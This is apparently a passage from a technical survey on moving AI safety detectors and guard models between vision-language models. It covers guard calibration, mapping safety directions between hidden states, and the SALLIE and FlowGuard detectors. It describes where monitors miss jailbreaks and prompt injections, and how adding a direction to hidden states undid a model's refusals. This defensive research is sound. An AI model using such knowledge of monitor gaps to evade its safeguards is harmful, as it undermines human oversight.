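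A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the guard's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Liu and colleagues tuned the constant on one small dataset and applied it to others. The average error on answers fell from 23.2% to 20.5% for Llama Guard 2, barely changed for WildGuard, and rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge. With only two labels, scaling doesn't change the order of answers from most to least suspicious, so it can't help the guard separate harmful answers from harmless ones. A defender who only needs to block or allow answers can reset the threshold instead.

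Which answering models are easy or hard to guard depends on the guard. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that add retrieved documents to a user's question. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions, added five Wikipedia passages to each, and had eight text models answer them. Five guards then judged each answer twice, once with only the original question and once with the passages included. The researchers measured how often the verdict changed, which they call the flip rate.

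On average, 8.4% of verdicts on answers changed. Answers from Gemma-7B produced the fewest changes for Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, but the most for GPT-oss-20B, a general model instructed to act as a guard. A defender therefore can't rank targets once and apply the ranking to every guard.

The flip rate measures consistency, not accuracy, so a guard that called everything safe would have a flip rate of zero. To see whether the changes mattered, She et al. labelled 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from correct to wrong. They did not repeat this check for each answering model, so Gemma's answers may have been easy for Llama Guard 4 to judge consistently but not easy to judge correctly.

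In the same experiments, a guard's consistency on questions didn't carry over to answers. Llama Guard 4 was the least consistent of the five guards on questions, where 24% of its verdicts changed, but the most consistent of the three Llama Guards on answers. GPT-oss-20B was among the more consistent guards on questions but the least consistent on answers.

Moving a guard to a system with retrieval can also weaken it, even if the target model stays the same. Of the verdicts on harmful questions that changed when retrieved text was added, 72% went from correct to wrong, apparently because harmless encyclopaedia text made the input look safer. One passage was enough to cause most of the changes. Instructing the guards to ignore retrieved text made verdicts change less often in most cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the changes on questions were for the worse.

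### Current multimodal guards

Developers now build most multimodal guards by training an existing vision-language model to classify content. Llama Guard 4 combines the functions of Meta's earlier text and image guards, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). That paper also describes its own guard for text, images, video and audio. The table compares four of the guards.

| Guard | Starting model | Size | Inputs |
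|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout, pruned | 12B | Text, images |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | 3B or 7B | Text, images |
| OmniGuard | Qwen2.5-Omni | 3B or 7B | Text, images, video, audio |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Gemma 3 | 4B | Text, one image |

GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Liu and colleagues first trained it on 123,000 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. They then used reinforcement learning on the examples it repeatedly got wrong. For some of these, they joined two requests and labelled the result harmful if either part was, to teach the guard to find harmful content in mostly harmless material.

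The 7B version reached an F1 of 85.60 on requests that combine images and text, compared with 54.86 for Llama Guard 3 Vision. For answers to such requests, its F1 was 73.22. The test data came from SPA-VL, which also supplied some of the guard's training data, and the tests do not show how well the guard classifies a new target's answers. The score on requests also did not predict protection against disguised attacks, as GuardReasoner-VL left MML's success rate almost unchanged in Jia and colleagues' tests.

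Zhu and colleagues trained OmniGuard on more than 210,000 examples, with explanations written by larger models. When they left images out of its safety training, its F1 on images fell from 78.3 to 76.8. This looks like much better transfer than Xu and colleagues found for refusals, which almost disappeared when images replaced text. However, the training data still included video, which is a sequence of images, and the starting model could already interpret pictures. The result suggests that a guard can apply what it has learned to a new type of input, but doesn't show that it can judge a new target's answers.

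Nemotron 3.5, from August 2026, is among the newest of these guards. Singh and colleagues report an F1 of 0.90 on VLGuard, compared with 0.65 for Llama Guard 4, and 0.71 on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 0.61. MM-SafetyBench consists of harmful requests, so if the researchers added no harmless ones, the MM-SafetyBench scores mean that Nemotron 3.5 caught about 55% of the requests and Llama Guard 4 about 44%.

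Unlike Jia and colleagues, they also measured false positives with images. Across three sets of ordinary questions about documents, diagrams and academic subjects, Nemotron 3.5 flagged an average of 3.0% of inputs and Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.6%. Most of Nemotron's errors involved forms and scanned pages, which can resemble private records. If either guard were used as an input filter, its false positive rate would be the same for every target that receives the same traffic.

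Nemotron's training data may also help it judge answers from new targets. NVIDIA's annotators prepared requests, three vision-language models answered them, and the annotators then labelled the answers. The training data therefore includes more than one style of answer, but Singh and colleagues did not compare Nemotron with a version trained on answers from a single model.

They tested how well it judges answers using only text benchmarks, some of them multilingual, where its F1 ranged from 0.75 to 0.95. They note that few public benchmarks label answers to requests with images, and the lack of tests on such answers is the main gap in the evidence. A test could send the same requests with images to several vision-language models, have people label all the answers, and report each guard's errors separately for each model.

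*Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks reused across models have succeeded against guarded commercial systems, so a guard model alone does not make a system safe.

### Training a guard on several input formats

Pham, Vu and colleagues developed a guard called UniGuard, which is unrelated to Oh and colleagues' *UNIGUARD*. Oh and colleagues add noise and text to the target's input, while the newer UniGuard is a text-only classifier with 600 million parameters. It addresses a different kind of change, in which the same harm appears in a new format. For example, a user might ask directly for protected data, or an AI agent might leak the data through one step in a long record of tool use.

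Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and presented each in several formats: a request, an answer, a longer conversation, a record of one agent's actions and a record of several agents working together. They trained the guard, which started from Qwen3Guard, with three objectives:

1. Label each version as safe or unsafe.
2. Give versions of the same case similar internal vectors if they have the same label, and keep them apart from other cases.
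3. Match the guard's confidence on one version to the probability it gives the correct label on the others, with a larger penalty for too much confidence than for too little.

On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or written policies to apply, the guard's average F1 was 45 points higher than the starting model's. On long agent records, F1 rose from 9.8 to 66.4 and calibration error fell from 49.2% to 7.9%. Without the second objective, F1 on the same records was only 42.6. The guard's average F1 on ordinary requests and answers fell by less than half a point.

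Larger guards trained for one format did poorly on others. PolicyGuard-4B scored 87.6 on the benchmark that matched its training but 7.1 on agent records. A defender who moves a guard from a chatbot to an agent should therefore expect to retest it, even if both run on the same model.

The method might also help output guards work on a new target. A developer could collect answers to the same request from several vision-language models and train the guard to treat equally harmful answers alike, whatever their style. Pham and colleagues varied the format of each case but not the model that wrote the answer, so this is untested. Their training data was also largely synthetic and contained no images.

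## Mapping a safety direction from one model's hidden states to another's

A guard model works without access to the target's hidden states. Other detectors read those states, and the simplest use a single stored vector, called a direction. To compute one, a defender runs attacked and harmless inputs through the target and subtracts the average hidden state for the harmless inputs from the average for the attacked ones. A new input whose hidden state lies far along this direction is probably an attack.

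Like SafetyReminder's soft prompt, a safety direction is valid only for the model it came from, because another model's hidden states may have a different number of dimensions and generally have different axes. The difference in axes probably explains why Yin and colleagues could not move vectors between LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B. A defender can try to solve both problems by learning a map between the two models' hidden states and applying it to the direction.

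### NEARSIDE on a single model

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, tried this with NEARSIDE, a detector of optimised pixel noise. Like HiddenDetect and SALLIE, it reads the target's hidden states. It uses the hidden state *E* of the last input token at the last layer, so it can give a verdict before the model starts its answer. The direction is

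D = (1/n) Σ_i (E_attack,i − E_harmless,i)

Each pair *i* contains the same question with a noisy and a clean version of an image. The detector flags a new input if

E · D/‖D‖ > t

The left side is the projection, which measures how far the hidden state extends along the direction. The threshold *t* is halfway between the average projections of the attacked and harmless training inputs.

Huang and colleagues optimised each noisy image for 5,000 steps. They kept a pair only if two judges agreed that the model answered harmfully with the noisy image and harmlessly with the clean one. For each model they collected 500 training pairs and three test sets of 500 pairs, based on different collections of harmful text.

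NEARSIDE's accuracy averaged 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. JailGuard averaged only 52% and 55% on the same tests. NEARSIDE's lowest accuracy was 71.0%, on LLaVA with the Harm-Data test set, where it caught only 43.0% of attacks. Lowering the threshold to −13 raised that share to 87.6%, so the original threshold caused most of the misses. A threshold can therefore fail on new attacks even when the model stays the same.

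### Fitting a matrix between two models

To connect the models, Huang and colleagues ran 5,000 harmless image-and-question pairs through both. They reduced each model's hidden states to 2,048 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. They then found the matrix *W* that best satisfies

W E_source = E_target

The mapped direction is WD. The new threshold is halfway between the average projections of the source's attacked and harmless inputs after mapping, so the method needs no attacks on the target. It is a form of refitting rather than unchanged transfer, because the defender must fit a new matrix for each target, but the fitting uses only harmless data from the target.

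A small example shows how this works. Suppose both models have hidden states of two numbers, and three harmless inputs produce these pairs:

| Harmless input | Source hidden state | Target hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) |

The map W(x, y) = (−y, 2x) fits all three. Suppose that on the source model the average harmless state is (1, 1) and the average attacked state is (4, 1), so D = (3, 0). The mapped direction is (0, 6), or (0, 1) when scaled to length one. The two averages map to (−1, 2) and (−1, 8), with projections of 2 and 8, so the threshold is 5. The detector would flag a target input with hidden state (0, 7), whose projection is 7. Without the matrix, the detector would use the direction (1, 0), and could not separate the two mapped averages because both project to −1.

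Suppose the source states of the harmless inputs had instead been (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3). Their first number is always 0, so they contain no information about how to map it. The standard solution sets the undetermined weights to zero, which sends the attack direction (3, 0) to (0, 0). The same could happen to NEARSIDE if harmless inputs vary little along the attack direction.

### How well the mapped direction worked

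In the table, precision is the share of flagged inputs that were attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector flagged. The false positive rates can be calculated from the other figures because each test set contains equal numbers of attacked and harmless inputs.

| Source → target | Test set | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate | Accuracy of target's own direction |
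|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 → LLaVA | HH-rlhf | 64.3% | 61.3% | 77.6% | 0.685 | 49% | 84.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 → LLaVA | D-corpus | 69.4% | 62.5% | 96.8% | 0.760 | 58% | 94.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 → LLaVA | Harm-Data | 74.7% | 76.7% | 71.0% | 0.737 | 22% | 71.0% |
| LLaVA → MiniGPT-4 | HH-rlhf | 77.8% | 86.2% | 66.2% | 0.749 | 11% | 99.4% |
| LLaVA → MiniGPT-4 | D-corpus | 80.4% | 80.3% | 80.6% | 0.804 | 20% | 81.1% |
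| LLaVA → MiniGPT-4 | Harm-Data | 97.1% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 0.972 | 5% | 100.0% |

Accuracy averaged 69.5% when the safety direction was mapped from MiniGPT-4 to LLaVA and 85.1% when it was mapped from LLaVA to MiniGPT-4. The mapped directions kept 59% and 81%, respectively, of the advantage that the target model's own direction had over guessing (50%). On Harm-Data, the direction mapped from MiniGPT-4 did slightly better than LLaVA's own, but only because LLaVA's threshold was too high for that test set.

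The false positives are a more serious problem, because no one could deploy a detector that blocks half of ordinary questions. LLaVA's own direction flagged between 0.4% and 9.4% of harmless inputs, while the direction from MiniGPT-4 flagged between 22% and 58%. A defender could lower the rate by resetting the threshold on the 5,000 harmless inputs already used to fit the matrix, for instance so that only 1% of them exceed it. Huang and colleagues did not try this, so it is unclear how many attacks such a detector would still catch.

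Without the matrix, accuracy from MiniGPT-4 to LLaVA fell to between 50.9% and 53.8%, no better than guessing. From LLaVA to MiniGPT-4 it was 32.8%, 71.0% and 23.9%. Reversing the verdicts in the last case would have given 76.1%, so that result is not random. MiniGPT-4's attacked and harmless inputs may be so far apart that even an unrelated vector partly separates them, with chance determining whether it points the right way. The experiment should therefore have included a control that sent a random source direction through the same matrix, but Huang and colleagues report none.

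They also conclude that 256 dimensions are enough to align the two models. This holds for transfer from LLaVA to MiniGPT-4, where accuracy averaged 86.0% with 256 dimensions. From MiniGPT-4 to LLaVA, accuracy averaged only 59.9%, and on one test set the detector flagged every attack but also 98% of harmless inputs.

### What data the map needs

A study of text-only models gives a likely reason for these losses. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, computed a refusal direction, the average difference between a model's hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this direction to a model's hidden states makes it refuse harmless requests. They carried the direction between 11 models from five families and measured

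recovery = (refusals with the carried direction − refusals with none) / (refusals with the target's own direction − refusals with none)

| Direction carried | Data used to fit the map | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Mathematics problems only | 2% |
| Refusal | 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| Refusal | Ordinary questions plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions | 102% |
| Random | Ordinary questions | 0% |

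The 32 added instructions made so much difference because a map can be fitted only for directions in which its data vary. Armstrong and colleagues fitted their maps with ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the map with a strength λ. If the data's total squared variation along a direction is *v*, the map keeps about v/(v + λ) of that direction. The fraction is close to 1 where the data vary a lot and 0 where they don't vary at all, as in the second half of the two-number example. They used these fractions to calculate a coverage score for the direction they wanted to transfer. Recovery averaged 99% when the score was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8.

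NEARSIDE's matrix was fitted only on harmless inputs, so adding a few attacks might improve it. This would be simple for harmful text or words drawn in an image, since the same input can attack both models. It is harder for pixel noise, because noise optimised on the source model often has no effect on the target. In those cases, the training pair would match an attacked state in the source with an ordinary state in the target, and the matrix would be fitted to the wrong correspondence.

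### Whether mapping is cheaper than starting again

Fitting the matrix takes far less computation than finding a new direction by Huang and colleagues' method. It requires running 5,000 harmless inputs once through each model, with access to the hidden states of both. Finding a new direction requires optimising 500 attack images for 5,000 steps each, or 2.5 million steps in total, plus the steps spent on images that the judges reject.

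In practice the saving is smaller. A defender needs attacks on the target model anyway to test the mapped direction, and could use some of them to compute a new direction there. Computing a direction may also take far fewer than 500 examples. Armstrong and colleagues computed the refusal direction in the target from 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, and it recovered 97% of the full effect. A direction mapped from another model using the same instructions recovered 103%. They conclude that mapping a refusal direction saves no labelling.

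### The convergence hypothesis

Huang and colleagues based their method on *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). It proposes that neural networks are coming to represent the world in similar ways, even when their training data, objectives and input types differ, and that larger scale and more varied training drive this convergence. Huang and colleagues say their results show the hypothesis holds in their setting.

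The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a linear map fitted on harmless inputs can preserve part of an attack direction between two particular models. The LLaVA model tested uses Llama 2, and the MiniGPT-4 model uses Vicuna, which also descends from Llama. The similarity may therefore come from shared ancestry, although the two models have different vision encoders and connectors. The experiment also can't show that models converge as they become more capable, because that would require comparing models at several levels of capability.

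The map itself may also create some of the similarity. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) point out that a flexible map can construct the target's own direction, so its success doesn't prove that the two models share one. They recommend a map that can only rotate the source's hidden states, whereas NEARSIDE's matrix can also stretch and shrink them. But the objection is weaker for NEARSIDE than for a map trained on harmful inputs, because NEARSIDE's matrix was trained without any attacks.

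The hypothesis itself has become more doubtful. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common similarity scores rise by chance alone as models get wider and deeper. After correcting for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled pairs of inputs, the paper found that most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The same inputs were still closest to one another across models, but the distances between them differed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that measures of overall structure and measures of closeness also differ in what they compare, which makes the contrast between their results hard to interpret.

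A detector like NEARSIDE depends on distances because its threshold is a position along a line. Even if two models agree on which inputs are neighbours, one matrix and one threshold may not carry over. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a more limited form of convergence, in which models agree within the regions that the map's data cover. This fits the results so far better than a general claim that models share their representations.

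### Steering image generators

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) transferred safety directions from text models to image generators. This task differs from defending a vision-language model because an image generator produces a picture from text, and the defence tries to make that picture harmless rather than produce a refusal.

The researchers used 1,000 pairs of prompts that described nearly the same scene with and without an unsafe element, such as a bloodied corpse lying on a pavement and a man lying on a pavement. The average difference between their hidden states gave a direction from unsafe to safe. The researchers fitted a map between the two models' hidden states on 27,000 harmless texts and sent the direction through it. They rescaled the result to suit the generator's hidden states and added it to those of its text encoder. For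 comparison, they computed a native direction on each generator from unsafe prompts.

The table shows the share of pictures that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe across 4,703 prompts, with Llama 3.1 8B as the source.

| Steering | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 28.6% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| Native direction | 8.5% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
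| Transferred, ridge regression | 11.0% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Transferred, rotation only | 3.8% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Random direction | 28.1% | 29.9% | 22.2% | 17.1% |

With ridge regression, the transferred direction achieved 85% to 96% of the native direction's reduction, at almost the same image quality. The rotation-only map appears to outperform the native direction, but it often damaged the images more. On Z-Image-Turbo, it raised a standard measure of image distortion to 73.5, compared with 42.1 for the native direction and 31.7 without steering. The random direction also had a large effect on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, so some of the improvement there may come simply from disturbing the generator. The two Flux models provide clearer evidence because the random direction barely affected them.

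These maps recovered more than the 54% that Armstrong and colleagues got from ordinary questions. The harmless texts included many captions, which may vary in much the same ways as descriptions of unsafe scenes. Qwen-Image's text encoder, Qwen2.5-VL, is a vision-language model, but it received only text in this test, so the result doesn't show that a direction from a text model can protect a vision-language model against harmful images.

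### Recomputing the direction on each model

A defender can also skip the map and compute a new direction on each target. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, do this in a defence called JRS-Rem. Their direction compares harmful requests that the model answered with harmful requests that it refused:

d = (μ_jailbreak − μ_refusal) / ‖μ_jailbreak − μ_refusal‖

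Here μ is the average hidden state of each group at a given layer. For each new input, the defence runs the request with and without its image and measures the change in the hidden state, Δh. The jailbreak-related shift is the part of this change that lies along the direction:

s = Δh · d

If s/‖Δh‖ exceeds 0.2, the defence subtracts *s* times *d* from the last token's hidden state as the model begins its answer. This leaves the rest of the image's effect in place, so the model can still use it. The defence can't stop jailbreaks that use only text, because there is no image to cause a shift.

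Wei and colleagues also tested whether the direction controls refusal. When they added it to the hidden states of requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused, the model answered up to 80.1% of them harmfully. Adding a random direction of the same size produced harmful answers to at most 1.6% of them.

The table shows attack success rates on HADES, a set of harmful requests, paired here with images that combine a generated picture and printed keywords. It also gives MM-Vet scores.

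| Model | Attack success rate | Relative reduction | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% → 12.4% | 0.85 | 32.1 → 31.6 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% → 2.1% | 0.97 | 35.0 → 35.0 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% → 6.1% | 0.81 | 39.5 → 38.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9% → 2.8% | 0.81 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1% → 2.0% | 0.82 | 57.6 → 56.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4% → 0.9% | 0.63 | 54.5 → 54.1 |

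The researchers recomputed the direction for each model from 50 successful jailbreaks and 50 refusals, and did not test one model's direction on another. Their results are therefore evidence for refitting the direction to each model. They did test transfer between datasets on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where directions from two other collections of harmful requests gave success rates within 1.7 percentage points of those from the HADES direction.

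The threshold, however, was 0.2 for every model. This was possible because s/‖Δh‖ is a cosine similarity, which always lies between −1 and 1. Jailbreaks tended to score above 0.3 and harmless inputs below 0.1. NEARSIDE's threshold is in the units of one model's hidden states, so the same number would mean something different on another model.

Recomputing the direction requires successful jailbreaks, which are harder to collect on safer targets. At Qwen3-VL-8B's jailbreak success rate of 2.4%, all 2,250 HADES inputs would yield only about 54, barely more than the 50 the method uses. A direction mapped from a less safe model would be most useful on such a target, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues tested this.

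## Keeping a detector's settings and refitting it to the new model

SALLIE also reads hidden states, but unlike JRS-Rem, it needs no successful jailbreaks on the target. Its labels depend on what an input asks for, not on how the model answers, so a defender can run the same labelled inputs through every new target. Azov and colleagues varied SALLIE's threshold and its other settings separately, so their results show which of these carry over between models.

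### How SALLIE scores an input

SALLIE detects jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in an input to override those of the application's developer). It runs the input through the target model once and records the last token's hidden state at a range of layers. It compares these with stored hidden states from about 44,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs, a mixture of text and images. The defender has to run all of those inputs through the same model beforehand.

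At each layer *l*, SALLIE finds the *k* stored hidden states with the highest cosine similarity to the new one. The layer's score is the share of them that came from malicious inputs:

p_l(x) = (1/k) Σ_i y_i

The sum covers the *k* nearest neighbours, and y_i is 1 for a malicious input and 0 for a harmless one. SALLIE averages the scores over a set of neighbouring layers *L*, and flags the input if the average reaches the threshold τ:

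(1/|L|) Σ_{l in L} p_l(x) ≥ τ

SALLIE's threshold often did not carry over from one model to another, even though SALLIE's score, unlike NEARSIDE's, is a share between 0 and 1 on every model.

Besides the threshold, the defender chooses a value for *k*, a range of layers, and the number of dimensions to keep if principal component analysis is first used to shorten the hidden states. Azov and colleagues express the range as a fraction of the model's depth, so the same setting can apply to a model with 24 layers and one with 34. They use separate settings for text and images.

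### Three levels of calibration

Azov and colleagues compared three ways of setting up SALLIE on a model:

- **Shared:** Every model gets the same settings and threshold.
- **Threshold-only:** The shared settings stay, but each model gets its own threshold.
- **Full calibration:** Each model gets its own settings and threshold.

Even the shared version rebuilds its stored hidden states in each model, and the "threshold-only" version redoes more than the threshold. All three versions therefore refit the detector rather than transfer it unchanged, and they differ in how many choices the defender makes again.

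The researchers chose the shared settings using Gemma 3 4B and Phi-3.5-vision. They tried 175 combinations and required a false positive rate of at most 0.1% on both models, using a validation set separate from the stored inputs. For text, 53 combinations met this limit, and for images 74 did, so suitable settings were not rare. The researchers left SmolVLM2 (2.2 billion parameters) out of the selection because no combination met the limit on all three models. They also held back Gemma 4 E2B as a new target.

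The table shows F1 scores, where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms.

| Model and input | Threshold, shared → own | Shared | Threshold-only | Full calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5, images | 0.90 → 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3, text | 0.70 → 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3, images | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
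| Gemma 4, text | 0.70 → 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Gemma 4, images | 0.90 → 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.98 | not tested |
| SmolVLM2, text | 0.70 → 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2, images | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The threshold made the largest difference for images on Phi-3.5. At 0.90, SALLIE caught about a third of the attacks. At 0.68, it caught 630 of 646 and flagged none of the 460 harmless images. The stored hidden states and nearest neighbours were the same at both thresholds.

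For images, the shared threshold was too high for Phi-3.5 because it also had to keep false positives low on Gemma 3, which needed 0.90. For text, it was too high for Gemma 3 because Phi-3.5 needed the higher threshold. This is why a new threshold changed nothing for Gemma 3 on images or for Phi-3.5 on text.

Gemma 4 provides the best evidence that the other settings can carry over, because it was not used to choose them. With a threshold specific to Gemma 4, SALLIE caught 623 of the 646 image attacks and flagged 3 of the 460 harmless images. But this is a single model, from the same developer as Gemma 3.

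The shared settings were the problem for images on Gemma 3. Full calibration raised the share of attacks caught from 54% to 71% by using only the upper half of the layers and leaving the hidden states at full length.

Calibrating more settings didn't always help. On Phi-3.5, full calibration caught every image attack but flagged 49 of the 460 harmless images, including 37% of those from one collection. It selected 11 neighbours, eight layers and a threshold of 0.06, so five or six malicious neighbours out of 88 were enough to flag an image. These settings worked on the harmless validation images, which all came from a single source, but not on more varied ones. A defender who searches many settings on narrow data can easily end up with a worse detector than one who resets only the threshold.

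SmolVLM2 did poorly at every level, so transferred settings can't explain its results. With the shared settings, no threshold met the false positive limit for text, so the table gives the result for the threshold that came closest. Azov and colleagues could not tell whether the cause of the poor results was the model's design, size or training.

F1 can also make these detectors look better or worse than they are. Of the 1,513 texts in the test, 913 were attacks, so a detector that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.75, higher than SmolVLM2's shared score of 0.68. Flagging every image would give an F1 of 0.74, slightly higher than Gemma 3's 0.71, even though SALLIE on Gemma 3 caught over half the image attacks with no false positives.

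### Setting a threshold on a new model

Suppose a defender moves SALLIE to a new model, uses five neighbours at each of three layers, and accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%. The score depends on 15 neighbours, so it is always a multiple of 1/15.

1. The defender runs the labelled inputs through the new model and stores their hidden states.
2. They score 4,000 other harmless inputs, of which the limit allows them to flag four. Suppose the five highest scores are 12/15, 11/15, 11/15, 10/15 and 9/15.
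3. The threshold must be above the fifth score, so the lowest value that works is 10/15, or 0.67.
4. They score 1,000 attacks. If 850 reach 0.67 but only 400 reach the source model's threshold of 0.90, resetting the threshold has raised the share caught from 40% to 85%.
5. They test the detector on fresh harmless inputs that resemble the target's real traffic. If it flags 12 of 4,000, the rate is 0.3%, three times the limit, and step 2 needs more inputs of the kind it flagged.

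An attack with four, four and three malicious neighbours at the three layers would score 11/15, or 0.73, so the detector would flag it at the new threshold but not at the old one.

Resetting the threshold takes only harmless data, because the attacks in step 4 are used only to measure the result. The amount of harmless data matters a great deal. Azov and colleagues had more than 14,000 harmless texts for this step but only 1,000 harmless images. With that many images, the limit allowed just one false positive, so the second-highest score determined the threshold. On Gemma 4, the detector then flagged 3 of 460 new images. If the true rate were 0.1%, three or more would be flagged only about 1% of the time, so the rate had almost certainly risen above the limit.

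New attacks can cause larger errors. With full calibration, SALLIE missed 4% of the text attacks in the validation data for Gemma 3 and 3% for Phi-3.5. On the test data, which came from other sources, it missed 23% and 34%. Neither model changed between validation and test, so a tester who changes the target model and the attacks together could easily mistake the effect of new attacks for a failure to transfer.

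### An attack source missed on one model

One source in the test consisted of 140 prompt injections that Azov and colleagues drew as text on plain coloured backgrounds. With full calibration, SALLIE caught all 140 on Phi-3.5 but none on Gemma 3, where it missed only 1% of the image injections from another source. The overall catch rate of 71% therefore does not show that SALLIE failed completely on one type of image.

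Gemma 3's hidden states did contain some sign of these attacks. When the researchers averaged the hidden states of all the input tokens instead of using only the last token's, SALLIE caught 76% of the attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless images. But the same change made it flag more than 80% of harmless texts on both models and 40% of harmless images on Phi-3.5. Whether averaging works better than using the last token depends on the model and the kind of input, so a defender should recheck this choice after moving the detector to a new model and look at each attack source separately.

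### FlowGuard's four features

Some providers reveal next-token probabilities but not hidden states. FlowGuard, the detector in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, needs only these probabilities. It runs the target three times: with the text alone, with the image and a neutral request to describe it, and with the text and image together. Each run gives a probability distribution for the first token of the answer, here called P_t, P_v and P_tv. FlowGuard reduces these to four numbers:

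U_v = D_KL(P_tv ‖ P_t)

U_t = D_KL(P_tv ‖ P_v)

R = 1 − JSD(P_t ‖ P_v)

S = [H(P_t) + H(P_v)]/2 − H(P_tv)

D_KL and JSD measure how much two distributions differ, and the entropy H measures how uncertain a distribution is. U_v shows how much adding the image changes the text-only prediction, and U_t shows how much adding the text changes the image-only prediction. R is the agreement between the text-only and image-only predictions. S is positive if combining the text and image makes the model more certain, and negative if it makes it less certain.

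The table gives an invented example with only two possible tokens and all four features in bits.

| Input | P_t | P_v | P_tv | U_v | U_t | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Attack | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.47 | −0.53 |

For the ordinary question, the first token is uncertain given either the text or the image alone, but nearly certain given both. In the attack, the text and the image point to different tokens, and the first token is uncertain when they are combined. In the paper's tests, S was the most useful feature for catching attacks, while R alone did worse than guessing on attacks that combine harmless-looking text and images.

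FlowGuard learns what is normal from 10,000 ordinary questions about images and uses no attacks. It uses an isolation forest, a set of 100 trees that divide the training inputs by random cuts. An unusual input takes fewer cuts to separate from the rest, and its score is

s = 2^(−h/c)

Here *h* is the average number of cuts for this input and *c* is the number expected for a training set of that size. FlowGuard flags inputs that score above 0.5.

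The researchers used the same threshold of 0.5 for every model but trained a separate forest for each one. Their claim that the signal is robust across architectures therefore depends on refitting. Refitting is unusually easy because it requires no attacks and no access to weights. On LLaVA-1.5, detection stopped improving at about 2,000 harmless examples, and 100 were enough for a fairly good detector.

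The forest might even transfer unchanged. FlowGuard produces the same four features on every model, so a forest trained on LLaVA would run on Qwen without conversion. It could still fail, because some models are much more certain than others about how to begin an ordinary answer, which shifts S and the other features. The paper doesn't report testing a forest on a model it wasn't trained on, although the researchers already had everything they needed to do so.

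### FlowGuard on four models

The table shows attack success rates with and without FlowGuard on requests from MM-SafetyBench. The figures for GPT-4.1-mini are averages over three sets of requests and have no undefended baseline.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4.1-mini, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 38.2% → 3.2% | 39.5% → 3.5% | 37.5% → 3.2% | 4.1% |
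| Words disguised as character art | 52.0% → 9.1% | 53.5% → 9.4% | 51.2% → 8.8% | 11.1% |
| Pixel noise | 51.0% → 6.1% | 52.1% → 6.4% | 50.2% → 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Colour cipher across image and text | 94.8% → 9.1% | 96.1% → 9.4% | 93.9% → 8.9% | 11.3% |

For each attack, the relative reductions on the three open models differ by less than 0.01, so FlowGuard kept nearly all its effect when refitted. But the undefended rates are also close together, as in the same paper's ECSO results. Here they are within 3 percentage points of each other, although the models have different encoders, language models and training. Results this uniform are surprising, and an independent repeat on models with clearly different weaknesses would be valuable.

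GPT-4.1-mini's interface gives probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so the researchers spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. With FlowGuard in place, nine attacks on the model succeeded 10.4% of the time on average, compared with about 9.0% on LLaVA. The researchers attribute the difference to the missing probabilities.

Without a rate for the undefended model, we cannot tell how much of the protection came from FlowGuard and how much from GPT-4.1-mini's own refusals. The pixel-noise result is especially hard to interpret because the attack needs gradients, which the interface does not provide. The images were presumably made on another model and may have had little effect even without FlowGuard.

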